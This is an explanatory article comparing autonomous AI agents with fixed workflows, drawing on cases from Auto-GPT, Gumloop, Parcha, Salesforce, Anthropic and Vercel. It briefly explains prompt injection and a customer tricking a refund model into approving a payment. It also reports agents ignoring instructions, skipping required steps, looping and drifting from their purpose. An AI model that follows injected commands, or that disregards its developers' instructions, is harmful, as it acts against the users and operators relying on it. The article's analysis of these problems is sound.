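# Security, cost and reliability problems of autonomous AI agents, and the return to narrower tools

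## What an autonomous agent is and how a workflow differs

An autonomous AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through other software. Someone might ask one to fix a fault in a program or settle a customer's complaint, then approve few or none of its steps. A workflow does similar work, but a developer writes the steps in advance as ordinary code, which calls the language model only at set points, for instance to classify a message or draft a reply.

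Autonomous agents caught developers' attention in 2023 with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a model plan and pursue a goal largely by itself. Some teams that built agents later replaced them with workflows or narrower tools. It is less clear how common such reversions are and whether the reasons for them still hold, because agents became much more capable and much more widely used over the same years.

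### The loop

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so anything else an agent does depends on the program around it. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) describes how the model writes a request to use a tool and the surrounding program, which holds the passwords and the working code, carries it out. A tool is any function the model can call to act outside itself, such as one that searches the web, queries a database, runs an operating system command or sends an email.

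A run is one attempt at a whole task. It starts when the program sends the model the goal, the developer's instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program executes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then writes its next call. A step is one model call and the tool action that follows it.

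In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defined an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal matters because the loop has to stop somewhere. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual exits, including an answer in a prescribed format, an error and a maximum number of turns. A reply with no tool call also ends the run. The developer sets the turn limit, but until the run reaches it, the model determines whether the task is done.

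At each step, the model reads its instructions, the earlier steps and the tool results, which together are called its context. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the context also serves as its memory of the run, and in the basic design it grows with every step. Developers measure context in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and model providers bill by the token.

There is a compact way to write all this down, which *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives as two equations:

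aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ; θ)

mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t (usually the latest tool result), mₜ is its memory, and θ is the underlying model. The rule π maps these to an action aₜ, and μ updates the memory before the next step. An agent's action at step 5 depends on the results of steps 1 to 4, so nobody can list its actions beforehand. In a fixed workflow, the developer writes out the actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on before the run begins, and the model supplies only the content of some of them.

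An agent's tools determine what it can break. OpenAI sorts them into tools that fetch data, tools that take actions, and other agents that the first agent can call on. An agent that only fetches data can mislead its user, while one that takes actions can also alter a bank balance or a medical record. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* therefore reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that change the state of other systems. Errors by such systems spread into records and the decisions that people later base on those records.

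### One refund request, handled two ways

In mid-2026 Google promoted version 2.0 of its Agent Development Kit, a set of components for building agents and workflows, by showing how each would handle a refund request. The agent has five tools, which fetch the customer's purchase history, look up the refund policy, issue a refund, send an email and close the ticket. Its instructions list the steps in that order and tell the model to follow them strictly.

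Suppose a customer writes that a kettle failed after two weeks. The model first requests the purchase history, and the program returns a list of orders. The model finds the kettle and requests the policy. The policy covers faults within 30 days, so the model calls the refund tool, then writes and sends an email, then closes the ticket. The run ends when the sixth model call contains no tool request.

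The order of those steps exists only as text in the model's context, so nothing in the program stops the model from issuing the refund before reading the policy, or from looking up the policy twice. The same freedom helps in unusual cases. If the purchase history shows two kettles, the model can email the customer to ask which one failed.

In the workflow version, code fetches the purchase history every time. A model then checks the complaint against the policy and must output either "true" or "false". If the output is "true", code issues the refund and a second model drafts and sends the email. Code then closes the ticket in either case. The developer set these steps in advance, and the model makes only one decision. Google reports 5,152 tokens per run for the agent and 2,265 for the workflow, but it simulated the tools' responses, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

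The workflow follows the steps its developer defined, even where the developer overlooked something. In the code that Google published, a customer whose claim fails gets no email, because that branch leads straight to closing the ticket. An agent with the same five tools might well have written one. The code also reads the verdict by checking only whether "true" appears in the model's reply, so "it is not true that this customer qualifies" would trigger the refund. These are ordinary mistakes in a demonstration, and a developer who spots them can correct the code for every later run.

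An agent also has broader access than the models in a workflow. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. In Google's workflow, the model that judges the complaint can only look up the policy, and the model that writes the email can only send it. The agent has all five tools throughout, even while it reads the complaint. The complaint is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written, as are web pages and incoming emails. Google argues that the fixed graph contains the damage because a misled model can't trigger an action outside the paths the developer defined. It does, but it doesn't stop a customer from getting the money by fooling the model into answering "true".

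A developer can add human approval to either system. The steps of a workflow are set in advance, so the developer can insert a pause between the verdict and the payment. *ADK for Go 2.0* (Klopfenstein and Maddula, 2026) lists human approval among the ordinary things such a graph must handle. An agent's steps are not fixed, but every action still passes through the surrounding program, so the developer can attach the pause to a tool. OpenAI recommends rating each tool's risk by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also recommends having a person approve actions such as large refunds.

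OpenAI names refund approval as a task that suits an agent, because it calls for judgement about exceptions. Google uses a refund as an example of when developers should use a workflow. Neither company treats its answer as universal.

### From a single call to an unattended agent

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents by what directs the process, which is predefined code in a workflow and the model itself in an agent. Real systems fall at several points between the two, and a system at any of these points could handle a refund.

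| Arrangement | Who picks the next step | What happens to the refund | Where a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | Nobody; there is one step | The model drafts a reply and staff do the rest | Before anything happens |
| Fixed workflow | The developer, in advance | Code applies the refund rules; the model writes the email | Wherever the developer builds in a pause |
| Workflow with one model-chosen branch | The developer, except at the branch | The model judges eligibility; code pays or closes the ticket | Between the verdict and the payment |
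| Agent with approvals | The model | The model requests the refund; a person confirms it | Before each action marked as risky |
| Autonomous agent | The model | The model requests the refund and the program pays | Afterwards, in the log |

The line between workflows and agents is sometimes unclear. Anthropic classifies one design as a workflow even though its central model breaks a task into parts that nobody defined in advance and hands them to other models. Judged by what picks the next step, that design is close to an agent.

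An agent that needs approvals and an autonomous agent can be the same software with one setting changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point by holding the model, tools and task constant and varying only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is and from what it has the power to do. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has a great deal of autonomy and very little power. An agent that has a browser and a file system but must ask before each action has more power and less autonomy. A developer worried about an agent can therefore take away tools or add approvals, and need not do both.

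A workflow with fixed steps may still have no person in charge. Many workflows start on a schedule and run unattended, as Weber observes, and nobody inspects what passes between their checkpoints. Workflows are more predictable than agents, because the process determines or at least limits the number of model calls. Weber classes the number in a coding agent (an agent that writes and tests software) as open and unbounded, with the user typically seeing only the final result. Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024) explains that one request to an agent may set off many model calls, with the tools in a different order each time, while a chain of fixed components lets a developer test and tune each part separately. Workflows are less flexible, however, and Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps or write the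 path into code.

### What vendors mean by "agent"

Companies apply the word "agent" to almost everything in the table. Willison asked for definitions on Twitter and received 211, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic specifies that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. OpenAI's *Building agents* also requires instructions, guardrails and tools, and excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Willison found a vaguer definition, about independent work, in the company's press material of October 2025.

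The word "workflow" is also used inconsistently. OpenAI uses it for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, so an OpenAI agent "executes workflows". Anthropic instead contrasts workflows with agents. Oracle sells "workflow agents" that combine a predetermined flow of control with autonomous reasoning. The workflow agents in Google's *Template agent workflows* run other agents in a preset order, without using a model to decide that order, and Google says one of them, the SequentialAgent, is not powered by a language model.

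Some of this is marketing. Gartner (2025), a technology research and advisory firm, calls it "agent washing" when a vendor rebrands a chatbot or an older automation product as an agent, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors in the market were genuine. A year later, Gartner (2026) was still warning buyers of supply-chain software about the practice. Weber, however, found a pattern in how vendors use the labels. Across 22 systems, they used "copilot" fairly consistently for software whose user confirms each step, and their later move to "agent" coincided with models that plan several steps and show the user only the outcome. She worked alone, relied largely on vendors' own descriptions, and calls her sample illustrative. Her finding suggests that the word "agent" has some meaning, but she did not measure how often vendors misuse it.

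Unclear definitions affect surveys more than product pages, because each respondent decides what counts as an agent. In a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, 65% of respondents said their enterprises already used them, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* surveyed 740 senior executives at large companies, and 51% reported agents in live use. But when asked what those systems did, only 24% of the companies had one that carried out tasks autonomously or worked with other agents. The rest had assistants, chatbots or models inside prescribed workflows. ChapsVision is also a vendor and may benefit from a strict definition, as CrewAI does from a loose one. PwC, the consulting firm, describes a similar gap among its clients, where "adoption" often means that employees use agent-like features in business software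 they already had.

For judging risk, it is useful to define an agent narrowly, as a model that calls tools in a loop and reads each result before choosing the next action. Because the model chooses the actions, a mistake at one step becomes input to the next and can affect a customer's account before anyone has checked it. Untrusted content also enters the same context as the developer's instructions. In an attack known as prompt injection, a stranger plants commands in a web page or an email, and the model may follow them using any tools it has. The model also determines how many steps a run takes, so the developer may not know what the run costs until it ends.

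## The case for fixed workflows, made by teams that switched

Several companies began recommending fixed workflows after trying autonomous agents that failed. Most of the accounts come from their founders and engineers, and the earliest begins with Auto-GPT.

### Auto-GPT and the $12 search

The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, broke it into tasks, put them in order and worked through them, adding new ones along the way. The program could search the web, and it stored notes outside the model for later steps. Richards, writing as Significant Gravitas in *Auto-GPT* (2023), called it an experiment that would pursue "whatever goal you set".

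Within weeks, Auto-GPT had more stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, or the Python language itself, according to Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2023). People had been using ChatGPT one question at a time, but Auto-GPT seemed to need only a goal. Chen thought the demonstrations were impressive but "cherry-picked".

Chen, writing for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, also described how these agents got stuck. GPT-4 could split a task into sensible parts but often failed to carry them out, and it rarely recognised when to try something else. It might repeat the same task, or imagine a step and then stall, because little outside information corrected it. Each repetition meant paying for another model call. Chatterjee reported in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* (2023) that many developers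 judged AutoGPT unfit for production because it could run for long periods and produce nothing.

Max Brodeur-Urbas, a programmer who found Auto-GPT on Reddit in late April 2023, saw many such runs. He first asked it to plan his girlfriend's trip to Italy and got a generic list of attractions, but he still thought it would change the world. He noticed on the project's chat server that many newcomers couldn't install Auto-GPT, and within about three days his team put it online behind a simple web page, under the name AgentHub. The company is now called Gumloop.

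Users soon complained. Whenever the team investigated a complaint, it found that the website had worked but Auto-GPT had failed at the task. Some users paid $12 for an agent that kept repeating the same Google search. Brodeur-Urbas came to believe that he could tell at a glance whether a request had any chance of success, and "95% of the time it had none". After a few weeks, users stopped coming back.

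Some of those requests were beyond any software of 2023, but others were easy. In Tizkova's interview *Gumloop* (2024), Brodeur-Urbas recalled people asking for a program to read a website and summarise it, which a programmer could have done with a few short scripts. These users couldn't write scripts, so they turned to an agent, which used model calls to decide what to do even though the answer was the same every time.

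Gumloop's replacement let users choose the steps themselves, at first from a drop-down menu and later by arranging blocks on a canvas. The model ran only inside certain blocks. "Almost none of our features are Agentic anymore," Brodeur-Urbas told Tizkova. The closest remaining feature was a block in which a model gave an answer and ordinary code used it to pick the next branch, much as in Google's refund workflow. Because a model no longer chose the steps during a run, Gumloop could also process many items at once. Brodeur-Urbas estimated that the time for a job covering a thousand websites fell from about a day to an hour.

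All of this is one founder's recollection. He published no count of failed runs, and the 95% is his impression. Still, the $12 search shows how one fault could cause both the unreliability and the cost, because an agent that doesn't detect that it is repeating itself also keeps spending money.

### Parcha's changing plans

Parcha, founded in early 2023, had a better starting point than Gumloop's users because its customers had already written down their steps. These customers were banks and financial technology companies, which must check who their clients are before doing business with them. A human analyst does this by following a document called a standard operating procedure.

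Parcha's agent read the procedure, wrote a plan and carried it out with its tools. It recorded each result in a scratchpad, a shared text that it consulted before deciding what to do next. At the end it compared the scratchpad with the procedure and approved or rejected the applicant. Parcha built these agents for identity checks, fraud detection, credit decisions and reports of suspicious activity, and the demonstrations impressed its customers.

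The agent did worse on real cases. Parcha's *Agents aren't all you need* explains that it wrote a different plan on every run. Even five checks, each run exactly once, can be ordered in 120 ways. If the agent wrongly rejected a bakery's application, the fault might lie in the plan, a misreading of the procedure, a broken tool or the final judgement. An engineer who ran the application again would probably get another plan, and the fault might not recur.

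The scratchpad made this worse because each task relied on what earlier tasks had written there. To test the ownership check alone, an engineer would have had to recreate the scratchpad as it stood when the check ran. An early mistake, such as the wrong company name, stayed in the text for every later task to read. The scratchpad also prevented parallel work. Checking a company's registration and checking its website are independent jobs, but the agent had to read the result of one before deciding to start the other.

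Parcha also calculated how small errors compound over ten tasks, but the result depends on the agent never catching its own mistakes. Its engineers' main difficulty was that they couldn't measure which part of the system was failing.

The way out came from talking to more customers. For identity checks, most companies turned out to use some variation of one process, so the agent had no need to invent a plan each time. Parcha wrote the plan into a configuration file, which in simplified form listed five checks:

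1. Verify the business's registration.
2. Verify its owners.
3. Verify its presence on the web.
4. Check whether its industry is high-risk.
5. Check whether its country is high-risk.

The first three checks run at the same time. Checks 4 and 5 wait for check 3, because the company's website shows what it does and where.

Parcha rebuilt its tools as well. An earlier tool might only look up an address on Google Maps and leave the agent to work out how to verify a registration. The new registration tool reads the PDF certificate, extracts the details and compares them with the application. Parcha could now test extraction against one set of examples and judgement against another, and two engineers could improve the two steps at the same time.

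In Parcha's workflow for finding damaging news about a person, a cheap model extracts the facts from each article, with tens or hundreds of calls running in parallel. A stronger model groups the articles into events. Parcha's best model then decides whether the wrongdoer is the person being checked or someone else with the same name, and a last step combines the judgements into a pass or a fail. One of Parcha's business checks can make more than a thousand model calls. Gumloop advised using less AI, but Parcha kept using a great deal of it and only stopped letting it control the order of the steps.

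Parcha reported that its workflows were "three times more reliable" than before, but it did not publish a baseline, say how many cases it had compared, or explain whether it was counting wrong decisions or runs that broke down. If failures fell to a third, the failure rate could have dropped from 60% to 20% or from 15% to 5%, and the difference would matter a good deal to a bank.

The fixed plan may not account for all of Parcha's gain in reliability either. In the same period, Parcha rebuilt its tools and dropped most of its other compliance products to focus on identity checks. The timeline published by Grep, Parcha's later product, dates the narrowing to business verification to November 2023. A small team doing one job with better tools would probably have become more reliable even if the model had kept some control over the plan. Money also mattered, because Parcha thought a dependable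 general-purpose agent might take years to build and its customers wanted accurate checks sooner.

### Advice to other developers, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, the software consultancy Thoughtworks first included autonomous agents in the Technology Radar, its regular guide to new technology. The entry, *LLM-powered autonomous agents* (2023), placed the technique in the category "Assess", for things worth exploring before committing to them. Thoughtworks warned of frequent failures and high model fees, and noted that at least one AI startup had already moved away from agents. It also reported that one of its teams had successfully built a customer service chatbot as an autonomous agent, which passed the customer to a human when it couldn't help.

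The April 2024 entry was more hopeful. New software such as AutoGen and CrewAI let developers divide a task among several agents with different roles, and Thoughtworks saw "exciting potential". By October, its own teams had tried this and had seen agents go into continuous loops and behave in uncontrolled ways. Thoughtworks then recommended time limits and human oversight, and pointed to LangGraph, a library that has developers lay out the permitted flow as a graph. The rating stayed at "Assess" throughout. The current edition no longer includes the entry, and Thoughtworks cautions that it might judge old entries differently today.

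In September 2024 a group of Microsoft engineers who build systems with the company's largest customers complained of "unearned complexity", with customers choosing agents before anyone had checked whether the job needed them. The engineers found that agents were brittle on real data, with accuracy and speed varying widely, and that most customers preferred a dependable system to one that could "flexibly fail". Some recent customers had ruled out agents from the start as too risky, so they had no agent to replace. The engineers gave no accuracy figures of their own, but they proposed building the simplest fixed path first, measuring it, and adding an agent only if it did better.

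Anthropic gave similar advice that December in *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. They had worked with dozens of teams, and the most successful ones had used simple patterns that a developer could combine. Besides the design in which a central model hands out work to others, the guide describes four:

- **Prompt chaining** passes the output of one model call to the next, with checks in code between them. A model might write an outline, which code checks against set criteria before a second call drafts the document.
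- **Routing** sorts incoming requests and sends each type to its own instructions, or sends easy questions to a cheaper model.
- **Parallelisation** splits a job into independent parts, or runs the same job several times and takes a vote.
- **An evaluator and an optimiser** work in a loop, in which one call drafts and another criticises.

The guide advises developers to start with something simpler than any of these, because a single call with good examples and relevant documents is often enough. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, and recommends testing them extensively in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions can't reach real systems.

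Much of this guide supports fixed workflows, but it also makes a case for agents. Schluntz and Zhang singled out customer support and programming as promising uses. In programming, automated tests tell the agent whether its code works, so it can correct itself as it goes. Parcha named the same two exceptions at the end of its essay. Both companies were open to letting a model choose its own steps, but thought it needed reliable feedback on its choices. A compliance agent working from its own scratchpad did not have that feedback.

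### Salesforce writes a script

The business software company Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform on which other companies build agents for sales and customer service. Salesforce Ben's *Make Agentforce More Reliable With Salesforce Agent Script* explains that customers once configured these agents through written instructions alone and relied on the model to interpret them. Agent Script, which Salesforce introduced in 2025–26, adds instructions that software executes. Olfa Kharrat, a director of product management for Agentforce, ranks it as the highest of six levels of control. At the lowest level, the model picks its actions without instructions. The levels in between are written instructions, company data, stored variables and fixed actions. For example, a script can make an agent look up a customer's membership and order history but let the model word the reply.

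Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes two of the company's own agents. The first wrote quizzes to teach thousands of salespeople about new products. On some days the questions covered the main selling points, and on others they focused on a small technical detail from a 50-page document. Salesforce calls this "drift", meaning that an agent strays from its purpose as it encounters new material. Salesforce says the agent worked well after the company added controls, but doesn't specify what they were.

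The second agent answered customers' questions. Salesforce told it broadly to be helpful, and it began recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then strictly banned any mention of other companies' products, which made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. A looser instruction, to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, fixed the problem. This example fits poorly with the case for scripts, because the rigid rule failed and an instruction that relied on the model's judgement succeeded. It suggests that a fixed rule works when the developer can foresee the cases, and nobody had foreseen that customers would need help with integrations.

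In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce was turning towards simple, rule-based automation. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied any retreat and said the company had become more deliberate about where it used the models.

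Salesforce concedes in its essay that scripting "may sound like a step backward" but argues that control makes agents more useful. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* recounts a longer response to the report from Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI division. He argued that a language model had never been sufficient alone, and that its reasoning became less consistent as processes grew more complex. "In industries like financial services or healthcare, 90% consistency is not okay," he said.

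In *Orchestration Was Always the Point*, the analyst Vernon Keenan mocked the talk of capitulation, arguing that large companies had always needed rules around a model. But he granted that early customers had run into real problems. The home security company Vivint found that its agent was not sending satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions, and other customers saw models omit steps when given more than eight directives. If a survey must go out after every call, leaving the decision to a model seems to gain little. With Agent Script, Salesforce takes back a choice it had given to the model in such cases, so critics had some grounds for calling it a retreat. The retreat is partial, because the model still interprets the request and conducts the conversation.

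Salesforce presents the script as temporary. It compares today's agents to interns, who follow a script until they have proved themselves, and expects to loosen the controls as it gathers evidence that the agents perform well.

Salesforce's *Proving the Power of Script* gives the most detailed customer figures, for Datasite, which runs a platform for company mergers. After its administrator, Grant Roberson, adopted Agent Script, the share of support chats that ended without a human rose from the low 60s to an average of 82%. But one of his new rules prevents customers from reaching a person until they have asked the agent a proper question, which would raise that share even if the agent's answers were no better.

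Roberson's review of 400 conversations is more persuasive. He found two without a clean answer, compared with an earlier failure rate of roughly 33%. Moderate counting errors wouldn't close a gap that wide. Still, he was judging an agent he had built, Salesforce published the result to promote the product, and the article doesn't explain the source of the 33% figure.

Salesforce's engineers had a similar experience with a harder problem. *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* (Sharma and Hegde, 2026) describes an agent meant to reduce wasted computing capacity. Across the company's cloud systems, 86% of containers (packaged programs that run side by side on shared machines) used less than a fifth of the processing power they had requested. The settings that controlled this were spread across several systems that overrode one another, and even experienced engineers struggled to tell which setting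 applied.

The team wrote longer and longer instructions, until the prompt resembled "software written in English". Then it split the work among several agents. The same inputs still produced different plans on different runs, and neither better models nor reviewing agents fixed this.

Taking the arithmetic away from the model did help. In the final design, an agent reads the configuration files and writes a structured description of them. A conventional optimisation program then calculates the new settings, giving the same answer each time for the same input. A second agent writes the change, and compilers and automated tests check whether it works. Sharma and Hegde report a dramatic improvement in reliability but give no figure for it. Their design still uses agents to read the files and write the change, because nobody could specify rules for those steps.

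### Why known steps are easier to test and repair

These cases all rest on the argument that if a process follows the same steps every time, a developer can write them down, and each step has a known input and a result that can be checked. When the system fails, an engineer can find the faulty step and fix it without disturbing the rest. But Microsoft's engineers pointed out that in an agent, improving how the user's question is rewritten before a search might also change which tool the model chooses next.

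Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*, extend the argument to auditing. They compare a workflow to a recipe and an agent to a chef who improvises. If a law firm asked an agent for a memo on a contract's risks, the agent would decide which clauses to read and when to look for precedents. In the workflow they prefer, code identifies the type of contract, and separate model calls extract clauses such as termination and limits on liability. Rules compare those clauses with the firm's policy, a model drafts the summary, and a senior lawyer signs it off. If the memo misses something, the firm can check the extracted clauses to see whether the extraction or the comparison went wrong. It can also explain to a client or a regulator how it reached its advice.

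However, a fixed workflow requires someone to know the steps in advance. Parcha acknowledged that its new system could automate a process only if it had a list of the steps and a tool for each one. Bulycheva and Schmedders accept agents for narrow jobs with clear limits, such as rebooking an airline's delayed passengers.

In *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* (2026), the technology executive Will Larson describes a way to find out what steps a workflow needs. His company receives automatic alerts about security flaws in its software, and he built an agent to pass the critical ones to the right teams. After he moved it from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, it became good at identifying who was responsible for a piece of code. But it kept forwarding less serious alerts, even when he emphatically told it not to. Each mistake interrupted a colleague, so he avoided using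 it widely.

Larson then had Claude rewrite the system. A script now reads the severity of each alert, which is a field in the data, and discards those that don't qualify. One agent identifies the responsible team and another writes the message. He reports that the new system works every time. Such rewrites usually take minutes, because a coding agent can produce the new version from the old agent's prompt and the logs of a few recent runs. For most recurring tasks, he now treats agents as prototypes and moves their decisions into code as he learns what each task involves.

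His case is a single anecdote, but it avoids two weaknesses of the earlier ones. He was not selling a workflow product, and he was using a 2026 model, so GPT-4's poor quality can't explain the failure. He also admits that an automatic check on outgoing messages would have fixed the problem while leaving the agent in charge. His dissatisfaction with that solution is as much about taste as about reliability.

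### What the companies sell, and what they sold next

Gumloop sold a tool for building pipelines, Parcha sold compliance workflows, and Salesforce sells the platform that includes Agent Script, so all three had a commercial interest in what they recommended. More generally, Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, notes that most published results about working agents come from vendors or from the companies that use them, and advises some scepticism about the numbers. The admissions of failure deserve more trust than the claims of success, because Salesforce had little to gain by revealing that its own agent recommended competitors, while Parcha stood to gain from announcing a threefold improvement.

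Two of the three have since changed what they sell. On March 12, 2026, Gumloop announced $50 million in new investment, bringing its total to $70 million. Its customers can now create an agent by choosing a model and describing the job in ordinary language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gumloop reels in $50M for its AI automation platform* (2026). In *Announcing Gumloop's $50M Series B* (2026), Brodeur-Urbas credited a drastic improvement in language models over the previous six months, writing that they were "finally good enough". Gumloop kept its workflow builder, which he still called a powerful feature.

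Parcha's fixed workflows suited its existing customers but were "very hard to generalize" to others, its team says in Anthropic's *How Parcha built a universal customer diligence agent in two weeks*. Every bank monitors transactions, for example, but one looks for large transfers to certain countries and another for unusual bursts of activity, and each variation needed its own code. Parcha then adopted Anthropic's kit for building agents and used it to produce a research tool for compliance analysts in two weeks. Anthropic sells that kit, so this account warrants the same caution as Parcha's earlier one.

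Parcha's new product competes with the kind of system Parcha once recommended. Grep's *Best AI Tools for Compliance Research 2026* criticizes "rigid, pre-orchestrated workflows" and promises that no two investigations will follow the same path. Parcha's first agents were so hard to test because they varied in this way. Elsewhere on its website, among the lessons it has drawn since 2023, the company still advises developers to "move repeated steps into code" and to pay for a model's reasoning only where it adds something.

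## The case for letting the model choose its own steps

Parcha had admitted from the start that its workflow could automate a process only if someone could list the steps. Nobody can list the steps for a lot of valuable work. A programmer looking for the cause of a fault, or an analyst tracing who owns a company, decides where to look next based on what the last search turned up. Supporters of autonomous agents begin their case with work like this. They also argue that fixed steps were largely a way of coping with weak models, and that the models are no longer weak.

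### Steps that depend on earlier results

Suppose some customers of an online shop can't complete a purchase. An agent reads the error log and finds that the failures come from the code that calculates prices. It opens that code, sees that somebody changed the currency rounding last week, and tries a purchase in Japanese yen, which fails. It corrects the rounding and tries again. If the agent had traced the failures to the payment company instead, every later step would have been different.

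A developer who wanted a workflow to do this would need to write a branch for every result. If each result could lead to three different steps, six results in a row would allow 3⁶, or 729, routes. General rules such as "open the file that the error message names" reduce the number of branches, but a developer who keeps adding them ends up with a worse version of the judgement the model already has. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* applies the argument to research, where people follow leads as they find them: "You can't hardcode a fixed path for exploring complex topics."

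The argument loses force where surprises are rare. A workflow can pass any case its author missed to a person, so the comparison depends on how many such cases there are. Let u be the share of cases that the author did not foresee, p_w the workflow's success rate on the rest, and p_a the agent's success rate on all cases. The agent completes more of them when

p_a > (1 − u) × p_w

Suppose a workflow succeeds on 98% of the cases it covers. If 5% of refund requests are unforeseen, an agent has to succeed more than 93% of the time to beat it. If 80% of the faults in a program are unforeseen, the agent only has to succeed about 20% of the time. The formula favors the agent because it treats all failures as equally bad. When the workflow hands a refund request to a clerk, the clerk spends a few minutes on it, but a refund that an agent wrongly pays may go unnoticed.

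### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's June 2025 account describes an agent built for the second kind of work. A user asks a question, and a lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, which the system cuts off beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on sources and limits on its task. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own context, and report back. The lead agent reads the reports and either creates more subagents or stops. Even this system has one fixed step, because a separate agent always matches the claims to their sources after the research.

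In Anthropic's internal evaluation, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched one after another and failed, while the team divided up the companies and found the answers.

Anthropic does not give the scores behind the 90.2%, which could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 40% to 76%. More importantly, both systems were agents, so the test measured the gain from dividing the research and did not compare an agent with a fixed workflow. The case for an agent here still depends on the argument about unforeseen paths, which is a good one for research, but Anthropic did not test it.

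Achieving this gain also took a lot of tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from reading more. Anthropic recommended the design only for tasks valuable enough to pay for it, and considered most coding a poor fit because the parts depend on one another.

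Early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 subagents for simple questions and kept searching for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded mostly by rewriting the prompts, which now tell the lead agent to use one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. It also used ordinary code to retry failed operations and save progress, so that a run could resume after an error.

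Salesforce's capacity planner had to give the same answer to the same input every time, and longer prompts and several agents had not been enough to achieve that. Anthropic could tolerate more variation because a research agent can take a different route on every run and still be right.

The account persuaded Willison (2025), who wrote in *Anthropic*, a note on his blog, that he was now "sold". He said he had previously seen little reason to run several prompts when one careful prompt to a strong model was usually enough.

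### Fixed steps as a repair for weak models

Analysts at the research firm Forrester had a joke word, "agentish", for products that vendors sold as agents but were flowcharts with a language model in some of the boxes. Forrester's *The Flowchart Is Dead* defends those products as a sensible choice for their time. The models reasoned poorly, remembered little and rarely corrected themselves, so developers gave up autonomy for predictability. Forrester argues that this trade-off now makes less sense for a growing class of work, because the models now do much of what the flowchart did.

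The longer context window is the simplest example. Earlier models could read 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, and newer ones can read from 128,000 to more than a million. Developers used to write code to select and summarise material so that it would fit, and they need less of that code when the model can read the originals.

Training changed too. Developers used to train models on examples of correct tool use or on people's preferences between answers. In the newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and receives a reward if the outcome passes an external check, such as tests for its code. A model trained this way practices recovering when a tool returns something unexpected, whereas in a workflow the developer has to anticipate that failure and write the response to it.

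Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, reached a similar conclusion about its own software in 2025. Its agent d0 answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. The developers had assumed that the model would get lost in the database or invent table names, so they gave it special tools, 17 in the published code, for tasks such as looking up tables, planning queries and checking syntax. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* explains that every unusual case required another patch and every new model more adjustments, until the team was spending more time on these tools than on improving the agent.

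The developers then deleted most of it. The new version, also running Claude Opus 4.5, has one tool for running commands in a sandbox and another for querying the database. It searches the files that describe the company's data, much as an analyst would, and works out the query from them. Vercel compared the versions on five questions:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
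| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The success rates are almost no evidence that either version is better, because there was only one failure in ten runs, and the old version would have had it half the time even if the two were equally good. The difference in speed is stronger evidence. The failed question took the old version 724 seconds, more than half its total time, but without that question the averages would still be about 163 seconds for the old version and 62 for the new one. The step counts are inconsistent, because the failed question took 100 steps, which would make the average over five questions at least 20.

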